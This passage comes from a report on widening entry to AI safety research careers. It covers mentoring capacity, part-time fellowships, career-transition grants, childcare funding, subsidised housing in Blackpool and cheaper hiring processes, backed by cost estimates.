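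Gleave thinks most independent researchers need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. For 76 people, that minimum comes to only 38 hours a week, or two hours each from 19 senior researchers. A funder could pay for those hours, but the people who can give useful advice on a research idea are mostly busy with research they consider more important. Research managers can take over planning and personal support, so senior researchers can use the time to discuss the science.

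Steadier funding could increase the number of supervisors, but slowly. If 30% of people leave each year, 24 of 100 newcomers remain in their fifth year, compared with 50 of 76 if 10% leave each year. The smaller group would therefore produce about twice as many people with enough experience to lead research.

Those people would be ready in about 2031. Gleave concedes that five years of training makes little sense for anyone who expects AI to transform the world before then. A funder with that expectation could still justify long grants to researchers who already have three or four years of experience, because those researchers could supervise others within a year or two.

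## Ways to open entry to people with less money or with children

Longer grants and sponsored jobs mainly help people who already have funding. People who can't afford the unpaid months before a first post need help earlier. Programmes and funders have tried part-time places, career-change grants, cheap housing and shorter application forms, and science funders outside AI safety have paid for childcare. They usually report how many people they accepted or how much money they gave, but publish much less about what those people did next.

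### Part-time and remote places

A part-time remote programme lets people find out whether research suits them before they give up a salary. SPAR offers this to students and working professionals but has not paid them. A parent who has to hire a babysitter at $20 an hour to free up ten hours a week would spend $2,600 to take part for three months.

Paying all 309 mentees in the autumn 2025 round $25 an hour for ten hours a week over three months would have cost only about $1 million, or $3,250 each. MATS spends about the same amount on stipends for 52 fellows. It pays part-time fellows $800 for a 20-hour week, so someone whose employer agreed to halve her hours for three months could combine the stipend with her reduced salary.

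The usual objection to part-time research is that it is slow. A twelve-week full-time fellowship provides 480 hours of work, which would take 48 weeks at ten hours a week. By then another group may have published the result, or a new AI model may have made the experiment pointless. With an hour-long meeting each week, the part-time fellow would also need 48 hours of mentoring for the project instead of 12, which is a serious problem when mentors are scarce. Smaller projects and fortnightly meetings would reduce both problems.

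Remote fellows also meet fewer people. They still get a mentor who can write a reference, which is probably the most valuable contact, but they make fewer casual acquaintances who might mention a job before it is advertised. A programme could bring remote fellows together for one week and pay for their travel and childcare. Many employees could take that week as holiday.

Nobody seems to have published a good comparison of remote and in-person fellows. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, but it is so selective that many of them might have done so even if they had taken part remotely.

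### Grants for changing career

BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs courses on AI risk, funds people to leave other work and move full-time into AI safety or protection against biological threats. Its *Career Transition Grants* range from $20,000 to $200,000. So far it has awarded 84 grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. The application takes about 45 minutes and the decision about two weeks, so applicants can wait for an answer before they resign.

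Under the grant's terms, recipients can't keep even a part-time job, so they can't stay on at reduced hours to keep an employer's health plan. BlueDot Impact does not employ them either, so they have to buy their own benefits. Recipients who find a full-time post must return the remaining money. That is fair if the post is permanent, but someone offered a three-month contract should ask first whether taking it means losing the rest of her grant.

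BlueDot Impact also wants evidence that applicants have taken concrete steps, such as research or writing. It accepts professional achievements as well, which helps people who have had no free time for unpaid research.

BlueDot Impact's smaller rapid grants may suit people who want to keep their job. The first 77 totaled just over $50,000, mostly for computing costs, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Each grant can now be up to $20,000 and can cover the recipient's time and living costs. BlueDot Impact decides on applications in five days on average.

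Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is more flexible, and pays for degrees, unpaid internships and independent study as well as career breaks. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, and the funder aims to decide within six weeks. The programme gave about $7.5 million between 2022 and 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions*. The grants are normally one-off, so recipients need another income when the money runs out.

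The published evidence on outcomes consists of four success stories. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, used her grant for a master's degree in London, and later joined the UK's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman did four months of part-time study and internships while finishing a degree at Harvard. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a start-up, used his grant for living expenses and now works on AI and biosecurity. He thinks his move would otherwise have taken several months longer, so the grant mainly sped it up rather than making it possible.

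Cecil Abungu's experience is evidence that a grant can open the field to someone. He was a constitutional lawyer. His first grant paid for a year of research on AI governance, and his second supported a PhD at Cambridge. Without the second, he says, he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree.

Coefficient Giving chose these stories, and they don't show how many recipients went back to their old work. BlueDot Impact's grant page gives no outcomes. When Coefficient Giving reviewed proposals from career-support organisations, it found that they differed widely in how they tracked results. One person who had successfully changed career said in a 2026 interview that transition grants were opaque and hard to navigate from outside the field.

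### Paying for childcare

The Packard Fellowships, which fund early-career scientists and engineers in the United States, are the best-known precedent for childcare support. The physicist Mildred Dresselhaus, who sat on the advisory panel, made sure that fellows could spend their grants on childcare. Martha Mecartney and Frances Arnold, who each had a first child in 1990, were the first fellows to ask to do so. Arnold later won a Nobel Prize for her research in those years on making enzymes evolve in the laboratory.

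The Packard Foundation says the option has been open to all fellows since 1991. Marine Denolle, a geoscientist who had three children while running her laboratory, says her family couldn't have afforded daycare without it. The foundation doesn't report how many fellows have used the option or whether more parents apply because of it.

Several institutions provide extra money for childcare, and AI safety fellows with children need the same. The Packard rule instead lets professors, who already have a salary, spend research money on childcare. AI safety fellowships would gain little by copying it, because a MATS fellow can already spend her stipend on a nursery, but then she has less to live on.

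The NIH has supported childcare for its fellows since 2021, according to the University of Kentucky's *Childcare summary*. UChicagoGRAD's *Fellowships Guide* (2025) lists the terms for German exchange fellowships (DAAD), and Dartmouth College's *RF Childcare Subsidy FAQ* lists the college's own. The Allen Institute (2024), a research organisation, helps people who attend its events.

| Scheme | What it pays | Main limits |
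|---|---|---|
| NIH fellowships | $2,500 per budget period to each parent who is a fellow | Full-time fellows only |
| Dartmouth research fellows | A subsidy in four levels, based on salary | One benefit per family; children up to six |
| DAAD | A monthly allowance for accompanying family | Mainly for stays of more than six months |
| Allen Institute events | $500 to $1,000 in person, $250 online | Excludes childcare the family would need anyway |

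The NIH payment covers one month of nursery in Berkeley, at the $2,500 a month assumed earlier. The application process would also be awkward for a short fellowship. Fellows must request the money in their original proposal, a progress report or a separate application for a supplement, according to Columbia University's *NIH/AHRQ Childcare Costs*, but a three-month fellow would want an answer before accepting the place. The DAAD's six-month rule would exclude people on nearly all the field's fellowships.

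The Allen Institute's funding can pay for a carer to travel to an event, or for the child to travel to a grandparent. This model would suit conferences and in-person work trials. It would help with some AI safety hiring, since people interviewed in 2026 complained about work tests that require several days in another city.

Programmes could afford to cover childcare in full because few fellows seem likely to need it. Twelve weeks of nursery in Berkeley would cost about $6,900. If eight fellows in a group of 100 had a child of nursery age, the programme would spend about $55,000, compared with $1.92 million on stipends at the MATS rate. If the offer attracted 20 such parents, the cost would rise to $138,000, or 7% of the stipends.

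None of the AI safety fellowships described earlier seems to advertise a childcare supplement. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, written when those grants were much smaller, listed childcare among the personal expenses BlueDot typically wouldn't fund. The newer terms allow living costs, so a parent could reasonably ask for help with childcare.

### Free housing in Blackpool

CEEALAR, once called the EA Hotel, reduces living costs instead of paying a stipend. Since 2018 it has housed people in Blackpool, an English seaside town, while they work on effective altruist projects. Researchers pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food, depending on what they can afford. The first stay lasts up to six weeks, and CEEALAR can extend it to a year. It also gives some residents an allowance for other living costs, based partly on need.

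A free place to stay could have let Ruth, the hypothetical researcher with $5,000 in savings and debt payments of $400 a month, finish her paper and apply again, as Nadia did with her parents' money. If Ruth could give up her flat and spent $300 a month on top of her debt payments, a five-month funding gap would cost her $3,500 plus travel.

About 20 people live there at a time, and 66 had stayed on these terms in 2025 by that year's funding appeal. CEEALAR gives its 2026 budget as £270,000, but its figure for the funding gap implies a budget of about £367,000. These budgets come to roughly £1,100 to £1,500 a month for each place, including building work and new programmes. At the appeal's exchange rate, this is about $1,500 to $2,000, between half and two thirds of the $3,000 cost of a month in Berkeley.

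CEEALAR claims that a stay raises residents' productivity by 106%, and its *Celebrating 2023* reports that 80% of the alumni who answered a survey were working in effective altruism, mostly on AI safety. The 106% seems to be residents' own estimate, based on how much they think they would have done elsewhere. They have reason to estimate generously, since they have just had months of free housing and the *End of Stay Report*, the questionnaire they complete before leaving, tells them that their answers help to persuade funders.

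ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, is a better example of what the place can make possible. The organisers of its British project met in Blackpool, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good as an organisation. ML4Good then received an 18-month grant to run 18 courses.

Residents are still exposed to funding problems because CEEALAR's own funding is unstable. It had four months of runway in November 2023, about a year and a half at one point in 2024, by its own account, and about four months again in late 2025, when it was also asking for £30,000 to repair a dangerous roof.

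CEEALAR planned a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people, partly to attract funders. Only the plan seems to be public so far. One reader objected that the field has enough structured programmes but lacks open-ended stays, especially for people who can't afford three unpaid months. The charity replied that it would keep the open-ended stays. It also said that funders understand a fellowship more easily than a house full of people working on their own projects, which is probably true.

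Cheap housing helps single people more than parents. CEEALAR's bedrooms in Blackpool sleep one or two, and its terms don't mention children. Paid fellowships have a similar problem. A nine-week programme in Massachusetts pays $10,000 and offers free housing to people from elsewhere, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. A local parent doesn't benefit from the free housing, even if rent is her largest expense. A funder could give parents the monthly cost of a place in Blackpool, £1,100 or more, to spend at home.

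### Mentors and regional programmes

The Belarusian critic of unpaid work, discussed earlier, also wanted more mentoring for under-represented groups and gave Magnify Mentoring, which focuses on them, as an example. A mentor can explain which fund takes unusual applications or read a first draft, and this requires little beyond the mentor's time.

Since mentors at MATS select women and men at nearly the same rate, women may need more help deciding to apply and with what comes after the fellowship. Nobody seems to have compared women in AI safety who had a mentor for this with similar women who didn't.

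Matching women only with women would also leave a small group of women with many mentees. If 28% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing fellowships this year are women, 560 to 700 women would need mentors. If women make up 10% to 19% of the field's 600 technical staff, 60 to 114 women could mentor them, with about 5 to 12 mentees each. Men and experienced women from other fields would have to do much of the mentoring.

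Programmes in low- and middle-income countries could help people who can't move to Berkeley or London, including those who can't get a visa. Condor Camp looks for talented university students in Brazil. ILINA, where Abungu works, trains AI governance researchers in Africa with money from Coefficient Giving. Abungu's career suggests that a personal grant can also lead to the recipient helping others in the region, though one career is weak evidence.

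In 2023 an organiser of Condor Camp said that projects in poorer countries slowed down or closed after FTX collapsed, and that some organisers had already moved on when money returned months later. The organiser thought young people there more often contribute to family bills and feel they have few chances at a career, so they can't wait for funding to recover. Steady funding may therefore matter more in Brazil than in California.

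The same organiser had doubts about expanding. The most talented people might find opportunities abroad anyway, and amateurish projects could put off local experts. Some people who had left poorer countries for AI safety fellowships were now helping companies build more capable AI. These are anecdotes and guesses, but good reasons to start with a small course and follow its graduates for several years.

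Even a remote programme may be unable to pay people in some countries. BlueDot Impact can't send transition grants to 23 countries, including India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from every country, so an engineer in Bangalore has at least one alternative.

### Hiring that costs applicants less

The Belarusian critic proposed that employers publish salaries, keep the first application under an hour, pay candidates for long tests and use references only as a final check. The experienced professionals interviewed in 2026 had similar complaints. Some had filled in forms that were supposed to take half an hour but required several essays.

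Employers can publish salaries at almost no cost. One critic described people spending five hours or more on an application before learning that they couldn't live on the pay. Most of the large AI safety fellowships state their stipends, but nobody has counted how many ordinary employers publish salaries.

Pivotal Research shortened its application form after using its own calculator to estimate the value of applicants' time. The main part now takes most people less than an hour, and each mentor's questions take 15 to 30 minutes. Shortlisted candidates still face two interviews and a work task. Pivotal has not reported whether the change brought in different people.

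Cutting an application form from three hours to an hour and a half helps people who have time for only the shorter one, but it may also attract more applicants. If 1,000 people complete the three-hour form to compete for 30 places, they spend 3,000 hours in total. If 2,000 people complete the shorter form, the total is the same and each person's chance falls from 3% to 1.5%. Employers also worry about AI-written applications, which make a short form less informative and a later test more important.

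Work tests can help outsiders. One organisation found that candidates with impressive résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The critic wanted employers to consider paying anyone they ask for more than two hours of their time. If an employer gives all 670 applicants a four-hour test at $30 an hour, it pays $80,400. If it starts with an unpaid half-hour form and tests only the best 20, it pays $2,400, and applicants spend a total of 415 hours instead of 2,680. Some effective altruist employers already paid for tests in 2022, but she thought they were a minority.

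A shared application would save more time. MATS uses one form for every research track in the first stage, and if several mentors want the same candidate, a matching process later produces a single offer. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact began jointly evaluating some career grants for a period of several weeks.

One interviewee recommended a programme from outside AI safety, the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates of any subject took one national assessment, and those who passed could seek a two-year paid post at any federal agency. Animal Advocacy Careers, which serves a neighbouring movement, has run recruitment rounds for several charities at once, and its early calculations suggested that this saved a lot of time.

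Sharing hiring decisions as well as the application form would be risky, because selection is so noisy. Someone with an independent 20% chance at each of five employers has a 67% chance of at least one offer. If all five rely on one panel's decision, that chance could fall to 20%. Employers can avoid this by sharing basic information and test results but deciding separately.

Seven of the people interviewed in 2026 wanted better feedback, because most rejected candidates couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly. Giving each of 670 applicants ten minutes of individual feedback would take 112 hours. One organisation instead sent general comments to everyone rejected at the same stage, which takes much less time but is less useful to each person.

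Other incentives favour well-connected people. Pivotal Research pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a candidate it accepts. This may well bring in good people, but someone with no friends in the field is less likely to get a recommendation. To reach outsiders, a programme could pay the reward only for candidates from professions or countries it has rarely recruited from.

### More applicants for the same jobs

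All these measures could increase the number of applicants without creating more jobs. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 places, and another 300 equally able people can't afford to apply. If a new grant lets them in, about 23 of the 100 places will go to them on average. The original applicants' chance falls from 10% to 7.7%, and the number of rejected people rises from 900 to 1,200. If each application takes 20 hours, the newcomers spend a total of 6,000 hours applying.

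Access is fairer, and the field gains a little because it chooses from a larger pool. But the 277 newcomers who fail may have less to fall back on than the people they competed with, so a programme that encourages someone to leave a job has a duty to be honest about their chances of success.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy has argued that training programmes do more than add applicants for the same jobs. In his view, employers are competing for a small number of people who can contribute immediately, while many capable people lack the training and contacts to do so, and a three-month fellowship can prepare some of them. This is plausible for organisations with vacancies they can't fill, but less so where 20 strong candidates already compete for one post.

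He also urged people to keep applying. A reader asked whether that was a good use of time for 5,000 applicants, and suggested that programmes publish the minimum an applicant needs to have a real chance. Publishing this would most help people with little spare time, though it might discourage unusual candidates whom a mentor would have liked.

### Help for everyone or for people in need

If a fifth of SPAR's 309 mentees could not afford to work unpaid, paying only those 62 would cost about $200,000, compared with $1 million for paying everybody. The $800,000 saved would cover the stipends of about 42 MATS fellows. To pay only some mentees, however, SPAR would have to find out who needs the money.

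The programme could ask on its application form whether going without pay would cause hardship, and budget for people who answer yes or probably, as the Belarusian critic suggested. Some people would claim money they didn't need, and others would keep quiet for fear it would count against them. If 20 of the 62 kept quiet and 40 others claimed unnecessarily, the programme would spend about $267,000, far less than if it paid everyone, but the money wouldn't reach nearly a third of the people it was meant for.

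Checking bank statements would reduce the false claims but probably make more people reluctant to ask. It would also miss family wealth, treating Nadia and Ruth alike although only Nadia can borrow from her parents. A programme could ask about parents' finances too, as many universities do, but that seems intrusive for a 40-year-old and wouldn't show whether the parents are willing to help.

Some rules avoid questions about applicants' finances. AI Safety Camp's plan to reserve stipends for low-income countries does this, but it favours a rich applicant in Nairobi over a poor one in Ohio. A childcare payment for every parent will sometimes go to a rich family, but it is easier to verify that someone has a child than that they are in hardship. The NIH pays a flat amount without asking about income. Dartmouth's four salary levels direct more help to lower earners, but they require more administration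 and come with a fixed limit per family.

Programmes should probably make small payments, such as those for work tests, to everyone, because checking need could cost nearly as much as it saved. For larger sums, such as living costs, a programme can ask about need after making an offer, when the answer can no longer affect selection. CEEALAR currently considers financial need while reviewing applications. The advertisement must still say that help is available, because people who assume they would have to work unpaid won't apply.
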